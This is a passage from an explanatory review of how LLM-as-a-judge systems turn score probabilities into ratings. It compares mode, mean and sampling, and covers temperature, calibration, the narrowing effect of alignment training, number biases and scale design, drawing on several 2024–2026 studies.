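The proof covers only pairs of items built in this way, and other pairs can have the same expected score despite very different probabilities. For example, an item with all its probability on 3 and an item with 20 per cent on 1, 60 per cent on 3 and 20 per cent on 5 both have a mode and a mean of 3. An expected score therefore often keeps more information than a modal score, but Wang and colleagues overstate this when they write that it preserves the full entropy of the judge's assessment. The proof also doesn't establish that the item with the higher expected score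 is better, because that depends on whether the judge's probabilities are accurate.

### Why expected scores are narrow too

The spread of scores has two sources: differences between items and uncertainty about each item. If S is a score sampled from the judge's probabilities for a randomly chosen item, then

Var(S) = Var(E[S | item]) + E[Var(S | item)].

The first term is the variance of the expected scores across items. The second is the variance of each item's score distribution, averaged across items. Rating each item by its expected score leaves out the second term.

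In the first set, the overall average is 3. Scores 1 and 5 are two points from the average and together have 50 per cent of the probability, while scores 2 and 4 are one point away and together have 35 per cent. The total variance is therefore 0.5 × 4 + 0.35 × 1 = 2.35. The expected scores are each 0.95 from the average, so their variance is 0.9025, or 38 per cent of the total. The remaining 1.4475 is the variance within each item. In the second set, the variance of the expected scores is only 0.0225 out of 1.05, or about 2 per cent.

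Modal scores can have more variance than the judge's probabilities. In the first set, half the modal scores are 1 and half are 5, so their variance is 4 even though they use only two scale points. A researcher who compared only standard deviations would conclude that this judge spreads its ratings too widely.

Human ratings contain both kinds of variation. Suppose the judge's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that people give a score 25 per cent of the time when the judge assigns it a 25 per cent chance. Human ratings of the first set would then have the full variance of 2.35. Expected scores would be narrower because they leave out variation the judge cannot predict from the item, such as disagreement between raters.

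Sampling restores this variation, but only as noise. If the probabilities for the first set are calibrated, expected scores correlate with individual human ratings at 0.62, and sampled scores at 0.38. Sampling also doubles the average squared error, from 1.4475 to 2.895. In the second set, it lowers the correlation from 0.15 to 0.02.

Sampling from an uncalibrated judge does not guarantee the right spread. If the judge puts 95 per cent of its probability on one score when people are evenly divided between two, about 19 out of 20 samples will be that score.

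### Which number is best

In *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) show that the best single score depends on how errors are penalized. It is the mode of the model's score distribution if only exact matches count, the median if the penalty is the distance from the correct score, and the mean, or expected score, if the penalty is the squared distance. Choosing the most likely score, which is the mode, therefore amounts to treating a 1 and a 4 as equally wrong when the correct score is 5.

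The table applies these penalties to an item from the first half of the first set, with probabilities of 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, again assuming these are calibrated.

| Method | Score | Exact matches | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1 | 45% | 1.05 | 2.55 |
| Median | 2 | 25% | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| Mean | 2.05 | 0 | 0.97 | 1.4475 |
| Sampling | varies | 30% | 1.265 | 2.895 |

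Each of the first three methods performs best under one penalty, while sampling is never best. Sampling's only advantage is in the distribution of the whole set of ratings, which none of these penalties measures.

The differences can be large when the probabilities have several peaks. Lukasik and colleagues imagine a short product review to which a model assigns a 30 per cent chance of 1 star, 30 per cent of 3 stars and 40 per cent of 5 stars. The mode, 5, is on average 1.8 stars from the correct rating, while the median, 3, is 1.4 stars away. The mean and median mostly did better than the mode in their experiments.

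The median also has an advantage on an ordinal scale because, unlike the mean, it stays in the same category however the scale is relabelled. An expected score is thus the best choice only if squared distances on the scale are meaningful. Lukasik and colleagues also show that expected scores are best for ranking items if the penalty for putting two items in the wrong order grows with the difference between their labels, which again requires meaningful distances.

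A developer should therefore choose the penalty before collecting the ratings. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives the general rule that forecasters need to know in advance either the penalty or which summary to report, such as the mean or the median. Squared error favours the mean, so a test that applies it to a judge's modal ratings penalises the judge partly for reporting the mode.

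### What temperature can and cannot change

Changing the temperature does not undo the collapse of modal scores. At temperature T, the probability of score k is proportional to p(k)^(1/T), where p(k) is its probability at temperature 1. This never changes the order of the probabilities, so the most likely score stays the same.

Temperature does change sampled scores. For the item with 45 per cent on the 1, the chance of sampling a 1 rises to 67.5 per cent at temperature 0.5 and falls to 32 per cent at temperature 2. The expected score also changes when calculated from the adjusted probabilities. It is 1.49 at temperature 0.5, 2.05 at 1 and 2.49 at 2. For the mirror-image items it is 4.51, 3.95 and 3.51. A low temperature therefore moves the expected scores of this set further apart, towards the modal scores, and a high temperature moves them closer together.

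A developer can make the ratings more or less spread out by changing the temperature, so a realistic spread obtained this way doesn't show that the judge has learned more about the items. Changing the temperature helps if it corrects overconfident or underconfident probabilities, which a developer can check only against human ratings. Lukasik and colleagues say that an accurate model would in principle need no such adjustment, but they found one useful in practice. Their main experiments reweighted the sampled answers to match a temperature of 0.25, which would lower the expected score for the item above to 1.12, most of the way back to the mode.

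### When a narrow set of predictions is correct

A narrow range of ratings is sometimes correct. If an item contains little information about the score people gave it, a good prediction is close to the average. In the second set, the expected scores of 3.15 and 2.85 are exactly right if the probabilities are calibrated, and a judge that spread its scores further apart would make larger errors.

Grouping items by predicted score and comparing each prediction with the group's average human rating shows whether a narrow range of predictions is justified or a fault. If the predictions are well scaled, items with a prediction of 6 will have an average human rating of about 6, however few different predictions there are. The predictions are too narrow if the human averages rise by more than one point for each point of prediction, and too spread out if they rise by less.

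Grouping by human score instead can mislead because, as with the clock drawings, any imperfect rater errs inwards at the ends of the scale.

*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) used surveys in which about 10,000 baseball fans had rated their visit to a game from 0 to 10 and then explained the number in their own words. GPT-4.1 predicted each rating from the explanation alone. Its predictions were within one point of the fan's rating 67 per cent of the time and had a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings, but they were 0.96 points too low on average.

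Fans had given an average rating of 9.9 when GPT-4.1 predicted a 10, and 7.4 when it predicted a 6. Predictions four points apart thus corresponded to average ratings only 2.5 points apart. Over this range the predictions were too low and too far apart, although Hong and colleagues describe the predicted scale as compressed.

Incomplete information would justify only slight narrowing here. The fans' ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.4. With a correlation of 0.82, well-scaled predictions would have a standard deviation of about 0.82 × 2.4, or 2.0.

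The direction of the errors also counts against lack of information as the main explanation. About half the fans gave a 9 or 10, and the average was 7.7. A predictor with little information should guess close to that average, so its largest errors would be overestimates for unhappy fans. GPT-4.1's predictions were instead too low, by an average of 1.56 points on texts it labelled as mixed or limited evidence and 0.55 on clear texts. One fan who praised the visit but complained about paying 40 dollars for parking gave a 10, and GPT-4.1 predicted a 5 in all three runs.

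In a follow-up, *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) compared four combinations of prompt and model on the same surveys. They revised the prompt to tell the model to put the fan's overall verdict first and not to penalise small complaints too heavily. With GPT-4.1, this moved the average error from −0.96 to −0.83 points and raised the share of predictions within one point from 67 to 69 per cent. Even then, 86 per cent of the predictions that missed by two points or more were too low.

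Hong and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the model giving complaints too much weight, which a better prompt can partly correct, and to fans not writing down how they weighed the good against the bad, which no prompt can recover. This missing information can explain why fans with similar texts give different ratings, but not why those ratings are higher than the prediction on average, because a developer could correct the average difference without learning anything new about the fans. The developer would replace each prediction with the average rating that earlier fans with the same prediction gave.

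Comparing two models gives clearer evidence that some of the narrowness comes from the judge. With the revised prompt, GPT-4.1 predicted a 10 for 68 per cent of the fans who had given one. GPT-4.1-mini, given the same prompt and texts, did so for only 12 per cent, although it came within one point for 77 per cent. The texts therefore contained enough information to identify many of the fans whom the smaller model scored below 10.

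### Fourteen models filling in a questionnaire

In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared mode, mean and sampling on a practical task. They gave fourteen direct-decision models, including JEV 1.13 and KEV-4B, the profiles of 100 real employees in Lithuania. Each profile listed eleven facts, such as age, education and position. The models had to predict each employee's answers to 68 questions about work, on scales of five or seven points.

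The audit turned the same probabilities into single answers in three ways: rounding the expected score, taking the mode, and sampling. It compared the results with the answers of all 263 people in the survey. The table's first measure is how closely the distributions of answers to each question match, where 1 is a perfect match. The second is how closely the correlations between questions match, for example whether people who report more energy at work also report better performance. The last row comes from an ordinary regression that was fitted to 163 other people from the survey and predicted answers from the same profiles.

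| Source | Distribution: rounded mean | Distribution: mode | Distribution: sampled | Correlations: rounded mean | Correlations: mode | Correlations: sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Mercury Decide | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| KEV-4B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Regression | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

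For all fourteen models, sampling improved the distributions but weakened the correlations between questions. In seven models, the match in correlations fell by more than half. This happened because sampling treats each question separately, so a simulated employee who happens to draw a high answer on one question is no more likely to draw a high answer on a related one.

The regression row gives the clearest evidence that turning probabilities into single answers can cause collapse by itself, in real data as well as in worked examples. The regression learned from real answers and contains no language model, yet its distributions also matched poorly when the audit took the mode or rounded the mean, and almost perfectly when it sampled.

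Because no method is best on both measures, a researcher who chooses one after seeing the results can make a model look better than it is. On the audit's combined score, JEV would rank 27th among 47 text-writing models with rounded means and 5th with modes. Most of that gain came from the least stable part of the score. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend choosing the method before seeing the results.

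The audit also measured how much information the profiles contained. The regression predicted individual answers only 1.0 per cent better than a forecast that ignored the profile and gave everyone the answer frequencies of other people. Differences between employees, the first term of the decomposition above, accounted for 1.2 per cent of the variance under the regression's probabilities and between 2.4 and 30.4 per cent under those of the fourteen models. The models' expected scores varied much less than human answers, as they should have, but still varied more between employees than the profiles justified.

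The models' probabilities predicted individual answers 6 to 55 per cent worse than the frequencies of other people's answers did. Most of this loss arose because the models' average probabilities differed from the human frequencies. Rounding each forecast to a single answer increased the loss to between 48 and 105 per cent. A survey researcher who wants a realistic set of answers could sample from such probabilities, but a sampled answer is not a good guess about a particular person.

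Sampling works less well for models that write out their answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also had data from 31 such models that answered 20 times for each of 30 employees. The repeated answers to a question had a median entropy of 0.32, equivalent to using about 1.4 scale points equally. The human answers had an entropy of 1.36, or about 3.9 points. A temperature setting below 1 may account for part of the difference. But when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, taking the mode, the mean or a sample gives nearly the same rating, so the narrow ratings must come from the probabilities themselves.

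## How training and the design of the scale narrow the scores

When a judge puts most of its probability on a few scores, much of that concentration comes from alignment training, the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The scale in the prompt also affects which numbers get the most probability and how many the judge uses.

### Four model families before and after alignment training

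Developers first train a base model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. Nearly all judges are tuned models. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

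The models rated machine translations in seven language pairs, corrections of grammatical errors in English and Japanese, and the difficulty of words in nine languages, all on a scale from 0 to 9. Each model scored every item ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Sato and colleagues discarded non-numeric answers, moved numbers outside the scale to its nearest end, and averaged the remaining scores.

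They measured how sharply the averages piled up by their kurtosis. For ratings x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is

K = average of ((x − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3.

K is the kurtosis of the ratings minus 3, so it is zero for a normal distribution. It is high when most ratings lie close together and a few lie far away. For example, if 990 of 1,000 translations get an 8 and ten get a 0, K is 95. If the ratings are spread evenly over 0 to 9, K is −1.2.

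For English-to-German translations, the kurtosis of Gemma's scores rose from 0.27 before alignment training to 128 after it. The table shows the change for all seven language pairs.

| Translation | Human scores | Gemma | Mistral | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 1.48 | 0.27 → 128.17 | 0.41 → 52.92 | 2.53 → 21.05 | 0.53 → 4.21 |
| English–Chinese | 0.20 | −0.06 → 21.57 | 0.73 → 11.33 | −0.06 → 3.96 | −0.05 → −0.84 |
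| Estonian–English | −1.24 | −0.11 → 11.64 | 0.53 → 4.93 | 0.98 → −1.09 | 0.47 → −0.32 |
| Russian–English | −0.57 | 0.40 → 9.70 | 0.17 → 6.33 | 3.95 → 3.11 | 1.81 → 1.80 |
| Romanian–English | −0.16 | −0.59 → 2.73 | 0.71 → 1.12 | 0.56 → −1.45 | 0.10 → −0.84 |
| Sinhala–English | −0.72 | −0.37 → 1.97 | 1.38 → 0.03 | −0.36 → −1.13 | 0.48 → −0.85 |
| Nepali–English | 0.97 | −0.34 → 0.45 | 0.58 → −0.19 | −0.64 → −0.95 | −0.39 → −0.77 |

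Sato and colleagues give two values for the tuned Qwen2 on English–German, 21.05 in one place and 4.21 in two others. The larger number matches Llama's and is probably a copying error, so Qwen's value probably rose from 0.53 to about 4.

The tuned models' scores tended to cluster around 8, even though the human scores were distributed differently in each language pair. But kurtosis rose in just 15 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair, including all seven for Gemma but only one for Qwen. It rose more consistently in the other tasks, in all 12 combinations for grammar corrections and 30 of 36 for word difficulty.

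Translations from Nepali and Sinhala were the clearest exceptions. Kurtosis fell in three of the four models, and no tuned model's scores piled up sharply. Sato and colleagues suggest that alignment training affects these languages less because its data contain little of them. But in their word-difficulty results, kurtosis rose in all four models for Sinhala words, from 2.2 to 18.4 in Llama, which counts against this explanation. The models' scores for those words had almost no correlation with human scores, so the models may have output a default number for text they could not interpret.

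Kurtosis also misses some kinds of collapse. If half of the ratings are 0s and half are 9s, K is −2, the lowest value it can take. Llama's K of −1.45 for Romanian therefore does not show that it used the scale evenly. Effective support would have detected ratings concentrated at both ends.

### Tuned models usually still rate better

Sato and colleagues measured accuracy by the correlation between a model's scores and human scores. Accuracy tended to be lower where kurtosis was higher, with a correlation of −0.60 in both the translation and the grammar tasks. Gemma is the clearest example, because alignment training made it less accurate in the four language pairs where its kurtosis ended above 9 and more accurate in the other three. In English–German, one of those four pairs, its correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

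Even so, the tuned model was more accurate than its base version in 24 of 28 translation comparisons and 8 of 12 grammar comparisons. Tuning makes a model better at the task in the prompt, and this usually outweighed any harm from scores clustering on a few values.

The correlation of −0.60 combines different models and datasets. A weak model or a hard dataset can cause both low accuracy and repeated default answers, so the correlation does not show that removing a pile-up of scores would make a judge more accurate. For the same reason, using kurtosis to choose a judge when no human scores are available, as Sato and colleagues suggest, is risky. A judge that picked numbers at random would look good on this measure.

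### Whether alignment training is the cause

The two versions of each model share the same architecture and original training, so differences between them must come from the later tuning. The comparison cannot show which part of the tuning was responsible, because the developers have not published all their data and methods.

The base models may also look better than they are. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that these models follow instructions poorly and may have produced partly random scores. If a model picked every score at random from 0 to 9, averages of ten scores would have a kurtosis of −0.12, close to several of the base models' values in the table. Some of the apparent spread before alignment training may therefore be noise, but not all of it can be, since the base Qwen's scores for Romanian translations had a correlation of 0.74 with human scores.

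Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, provide stronger evidence about cause, although from a different task. They told models to pick answers at random with given probabilities, such as A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and measured the total variation distance between the distribution of 200 answers and the target. OLMo-2 suits this test because its developers released every stage of its training. Its average distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

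More training of any kind might have had this effect, so Jang and colleagues also looked at a version of Qwen2.5 that its developers had trained further on large amounts of non-instruction text. Its distance was 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version's was 0.54.

They also varied the amount of tuning directly. A tuned model differs from its base model by some change in each of its parameters, and one can apply only part of that change, or more than all of it:

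parameters = base + α × (tuned − base).

For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.20 with none of the change from instruction tuning, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125 per cent of it. The prompt stayed the same throughout. OLMo-2 showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that instruction tuning itself makes answers more concentrated.

The effect appears in a model's probabilities as well as in its answers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probability a model gives each number when it has to give a random integer. Tuning moved the probabilities further from an even spread in all 15 pairs of models. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance from an even spread rose from 0.145 to 0.260 in the least affected model and from 0.135 to 0.966 in Gemma 3 4B, which put almost all its probability on 17 after tuning.

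Longer answers also become less varied after alignment training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from Qwen3-14B and grouped them by similar wording. The ten answers formed an average of 9.3 groups before the training and 3.6 after it.

The random-number experiments show that tuning concentrates probabilities, but they don't measure how much of a judge's confidence is misplaced. Concentration is an error when every number should be equally likely, but it may be justified in a rating task, since a judge reading an obviously excellent essay should be confident.

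In one of Jang and colleagues' experiments that is closer to rating, GPT-4o answered survey questions on five-point scales while playing people with particular demographic traits. It answered each question 50 times as each person, and for 57 per cent of the person-question pairs it gave the same answer every time. When it was asked instead to estimate what share of the population would choose each answer, the total variation distance from the real survey results was 0.22 rather than 0.46. GPT-4o therefore had information about the spread of opinion that its single answers did not reveal.

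### Temperature, calibration and a different range

Sato and colleagues tried three ways of undoing the pile-up in the tuned models, using the English–German translations and the English grammar corrections.

A higher temperature reduced kurtosis, especially in the models whose scores were most concentrated on a few values. Accuracy for the translations was highest at a temperature of 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other models, and higher temperatures made the scores more varied but less accurate.

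Calibration gives less weight to scores that a model uses more often than people do. Let p(y) be how often the model gives score y across the dataset, and q(y) how often people do. Each of an item's ten sampled scores gets a weight proportional to q(y) / p(y), and the item's final score is the weighted average. The method needs some human ratings to estimate q.

| Model | Translation: kurtosis | Translation: accuracy | Grammar: kurtosis | Grammar: accuracy |
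|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 128.2 → 47.9 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 1.0 → 2.1 | 0.43 → 0.43 |
| Mistral | 52.9 → 3.4 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 8.5 → 0.1 | 0.25 → 0.30 |
| Llama 3 | 21.1 → 11.9 | 0.35 → 0.38 | 3.5 → 1.0 | 0.18 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2 | 4.2 → 2.7 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 2.2 → 8.2 | 0.37 → 0.35 |

For Llama's grammar scores, calibration removed most of the excess kurtosis and nearly all of the accuracy.

Suppose a model gives a score of 8 three times as often as people do, and a 6 only a third as often. To correct for this, each 8 gets a weight of 1/3 and each 6 a weight of 3. If the model's ten scores for an item are nine 8s and one 6, the 8s have a total weight of 3, the same as the single 6, so the final score is 7 instead of the plain average of 7.8. An item with ten 8s still gets an 8. A single stray sample can therefore move an item's score by a whole point, which spreads the scores out without necessarily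 adding information.

Changing the range worked best overall. In the grammar task, moving from 0–9 to 1–5 lowered kurtosis in all four models and raised accuracy in three. Llama's correlation, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.25. But no range was best in every case. Gemma rated translations best on a scale of 1 to 100, and even then its correlation was only 0.14, compared with 0.33 for its base version. A developer would need human ratings to find the best range for a given model and task.

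### Favourite numbers

Models give some numbers more often than others, and this is easiest to see on long scales. For *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) collected 64,000 ratings of summaries from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a scale of 1 to 100. Most of the ratings were between 70 and 100, with very high peaks at 90 and 95. The models hardly used the numbers from 1 to 60 and rarely gave a score such as 92.

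Newer models still concentrate their ratings on a few scores. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three recent models rate 15,406 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Each model used between 33 and 37 of the 101 possible scores. Multiples of five made up 75 per cent of the ratings from Nemotron 3 Nano, 96 per cent from Qwen3.5 9B and almost 100 per cent from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

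People favour round numbers too, and the models may have learned this pattern from human writing, where a mark of 90 is more common than one of 92. School marks below 60 are also rare in many places. Stureborg and colleagues note both similarities but do not settle how the pattern passes from text to model.

Tuned models favour round numbers when they give marks, but Ansari found that they almost never chose multiples of ten when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. Base models chose them about as often as chance would predict. A general bias toward round numbers is therefore too simple an explanation for the marks.

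This is a problem for a correction that Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, propose. They first measure how likely a model is to give each score when it should pick a random number from the scale. Call this P(y), and let U be the probability each score would have if all were equally likely. The correction for score y is

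B(y) = ln U − ln P(y).

When the model rates a real item, the correction adds λB(y) to the logit of each score. The strength λ, between 0.1 and 1, is set using a sample of items with human ratings. At λ = 1, the correction divides each score's probability by P(y), its random-number probability, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a judge gives the scores 1 to 5 probabilities of 5, 5, 20, 60 and 10 per cent, and its random-number probabilities are 10, 10, 20, 50 and 10 per cent. The corrected probability of a 4 falls from 60 to 29 per cent, and that of a 5 rises from 10 to 24 per cent.

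Asato and colleagues tested this with expected scores on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their better version added a description of the rating task to the random-number prompt. They also tested an older correction, which measures a model's preferences by having it rate an empty input such as "N/A". The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores.

| Task | No correction | Random-number correction | Empty-input correction |
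|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.617 | 0.628 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.138 | 0.156 |

The averages make the correction look more reliable than it was. Most of the gain for sentence similarity came from Llama 3.1, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average for the other four models rose only from 0.75 to 0.78.

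The correction did little to improve the models' ratings of helpfulness, which people had rated from 0 to 4. Most of the human scores were high, with 4 the most common, but four of the five models gave most answers a 3. The random-number prompts did not reveal this tendency, because the models rarely picked 3 as a random number. The correction therefore made a 3 even more likely.

Something similar would probably happen on a scale of 0 to 100. When asked for a random number, tuned models almost never give a multiple of ten, so the correction would raise the probability of the scores that judges already overuse.

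The measured bias towards particular numbers also depends on the test method. In Asato and colleagues' tests, Llama was biased towards the highest number on the scale, and Qwen and Mistral were often biased towards 1. In Ansari's tests, tuned models almost never gave the lowest or highest number, even on a scale of 1 to 5. The prompts differed, and Ansari counted only answers that contained just a number. Adding the task description also changed the biases considerably. A model does not seem to have a fixed bias that a developer could measure once and subtract.

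### The same texts on 16 scales

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* tested how much the scale changes a judge's ratings. Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rated the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. They rated every text on 16 scales, which covered every combination of length (3, 5, 11 or 21 points), number format (whole numbers only, or decimals too) and range (with or without negative numbers). A five-point scale, for example, ran from 1 to 5 or from −2 to 2.

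The researchers converted all scores to a 0-to-1 range and divided it into three equal parts, such as negative, neutral and positive. They then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one feature.

| Feature changed | Average shift in score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or decimals | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Negative numbers or none | 0.085 | 20.3% |

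Rounding explains some of these shifts. Whole-number scores on a three-point scale can only become 0, 0.5 or 1 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a judge's unrounded scores were spread evenly over that range, rounding would move them by an average of 0.125, which could account for most of the measured shift of 0.146. On a 21-point scale, rounding would move scores by only 0.0125, but the measured shift was 0.078. Chance may explain part of the rest, because the models sampled their answers and the comparison does not subtract how much a model's ratings of the same text vary on the same scale.

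The effect was largest for toxicity, where 29 to 40 per cent of texts changed category, depending on the feature, compared with 13 to 15 per cent for political leaning and 8 to 10 per cent for sentiment. Negative numbers were a particular problem for toxicity. When decimals were allowed, 47 to 52 per cent of comments counted as highly toxic on scales centred on zero, compared with 12 to 22 per cent on scales without negative numbers. The models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" even when it was the midpoint, which put harmless comments in the middle of the scale and mildly toxic ones near the top.

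For the other two tasks, the distribution of ratings had roughly the same shape on every scale. Sentiment ratings stayed polarised, with 39 to 48 per cent in the lowest third of the scale, 32 to 44 per cent in the highest third and 8 to 27 per cent in between.

Between 44 and 67 per cent of the political ratings were in the middle third of the scale, compared with 19 per cent of the human labels. But those labels describe the news outlet, and a single sentence from a partisan outlet can be neutral. The prompt also told the models to use the midpoint whenever a sentence gave no clear evidence. The ratings may therefore be more accurate than the comparison suggests.

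A detailed rubric that described several aspects of each quality barely changed the average shift in ratings or the share of texts that changed category. More reasoning before the answer made the ratings only slightly more stable, and written reasoning can also concentrate the probability on fewer scores. The instability therefore seems to come less from unclear criteria than from how models turn a judgement into a number.

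Unusual ranges change the scores more. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers on 13 ranges and converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. Of the converted scores, 14 per cent differed by more than ten points from those given on a scale of 0 to 5. On a range of 0.74 to 1.48, 24 per cent did. The choice of range affected scores more on tasks that require judgement, such as rating a piece of writing, than on tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics.

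In a further test, Kim and colleagues converted scores to a scale out of 100 and found that 16 per cent moved by more than ten points when the original range was 6 to 7, compared with 82 per cent when it was 6.2 to 7.2. This may be because the judge tends to give round numbers. A 7 converts to 100 on the first range but only 80 on the second.

### Whether more scale points add information

A longer scale allows finer distinctions, but the judge may not make them, or may make them at random. Let S be the judge's rating and R the human rating of an item. The information that S carries about R is

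I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R),

where H(S) is the entropy of the judge's ratings and H(S | R) is the entropy that remains among items with the same human rating. Since the information cannot exceed H(S), a judge that uses four scores equally often can convey at most ln 4, or 1.39, and one that uses ten can convey at most ln 10, or 2.30. Using more scores only raises this limit. If a judge replaces each 4 on a five-point scale with a 75, 80 or 85 chosen at random, both entropies rise by the same amount and the information stays the same.

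In the most direct test, Gondara and colleagues changed only the scale and kept the answers and the rest of the prompt the same. The effective support was 3.3 to 4.4 points on a scale of 1 to 5, and 9.1 to 12.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The longer scale has about twenty times as many points, but the judges effectively used only two to three times as many.

Some of the additional distinctions were informative. The rank correlation with reference scores rose from 0.69 to 0.72 for DeepSeek, from 0.68 to 0.71 for Qwen and from 0.43 to 0.53 for Nemotron. But GPT-4 produced the reference scores, so the gain may partly reflect tendencies that language models share.

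The longer scale also produced fewer ties. Gondara and colleagues wanted to select the best of about four answers to each prompt. On a scale of 1 to 5, two or more answers tied for the top score on 60 to 66 per cent of prompts, so the choice between them had to be random. On a scale of 0 to 100, this happened on 40 to 47 per cent. When they trained small models on the answers selected using DeepSeek's scores, they found no clear difference between the two scales, although their test could have missed a small one.

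Longer scales do not steadily improve agreement with human ratings in the studies that measure it. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4's average rank correlation with human ratings of summaries was 0.34 on a scale of 1 to 5, 0.43 on 1 to 10 and 0.38 on 1 to 100. When the current models rated sentiment, whole-number scales with three points gave the lowest correlations with human ratings, between 0.87 and 0.90, and the highest on any scale was 0.95. For political leaning, agreement with the labels fell as whole-number scales grew from 3 to 21 points, but the labels had only three categories, which favours the three-point scale.

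In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models rated 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale, where 1 means identical scores.

Li and colleagues give only weak evidence for their conclusion that 0 to 5 is the best scale overall. The differences between scales were small, and the six sets of items had only 25 items each. The 0 to 5 scale gave the best agreement on four of the sets, but 0 to 100 was best for sentence similarity and 0 to 10 for open-ended chatbot answers.

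The human raters may also partly explain the poor result for the 0 to 10 scale. The six men agreed with each other less on that scale than on 0 to 5 (reliability of 0.84 versus 0.90), while the six women were equally consistent on both. The men's agreement with the models also fell more than the women's.

This study cannot show how many scale points are best, because all raters could use fractions on all three scales. A rater could give a 3.7 on the 0-to-5 scale, so the shorter range did not force coarser distinctions.

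The evidence suggests that moving from three or five points to about ten can add some information, but that most points on a 100-point scale go unused. Gao and colleagues also found that collapse gets worse as a scale divides the same items into more levels. These findings apply to judges that return a single number, since expected scores can fall between scale points.

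## Averaging over the probabilities of the possible scores

A developer can keep more of the spread in a judge's ratings by recording the probability-weighted average of the possible scores for each item instead of the most likely score. This takes one call to the model and no further training, but it requires the model's token probabilities, which some companies do not provide for their newest models.

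### From token probabilities to an expected score

Liu, Iter and colleagues published an early version of the method, G-Eval, in 2023. They had found that judges' ratings clustered on a few whole numbers, which weakened the rank correlation with human ratings, as Hsiao (2026) recounts in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model first writes general instructions for the task, such as the steps for assessing whether a summary is coherent. It then rates each item with those instructions in the prompt, and the expected score replaces the single number.

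The prompt should ask for the number alone, so that the first token of the answer is the score. With open models a developer can make sure of this by writing the start of the answer, such as "Rating A:", and letting the model continue, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of judgment distributions. The developer then reads the probability of each allowed score at that position, rescales these probabilities to add up to one, and takes the average:

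expected score = Σ k P(k) / Σ P(k).

Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 20 per cent to a score of 3, 50 per cent to a 4, 20 per cent to a 5, and the remaining 10 per cent to words that aren't scores. The weighted sum is 3.6 and the total probability of the scores is 0.9, so the expected score is 3.6 divided by 0.9, or 4.0. Without the division, the item would get 0.4 points less only because the judge might have begun its answer with a word.

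In *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) use this procedure at the job site Indeed to rank candidates on a scale of 1 to 5. Where an interface allows it, they also restrict the model's output to the five grades.

Averaging needs more care when a score spans several tokens. If a model writes 10 as a 1 followed by a 0, the probability of the token "1" includes the probability of a 10. If the model assigns an item a 70 per cent probability of a 10 and 30 per cent of a 9, the item should get 9.7, but a program that uses only the first token would give it 3.4.

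Calculating the average exactly requires a separate run of the model for every possible first digit. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) approximates it for two-digit numbers by averaging the tens digit and the units digit separately, as if they were independent. Suppose a model gives 60 per cent to a first digit of 9 and 40 per cent to an 8. It writes the 9, then gives 80 per cent to a second digit of 0 and 20 per cent to a 5. The approximation is 86 + 1 = 87. If the model would always have written a 5 after an 8, the true average is 88.6. The error is small because the tens digit accounts for most of the number.

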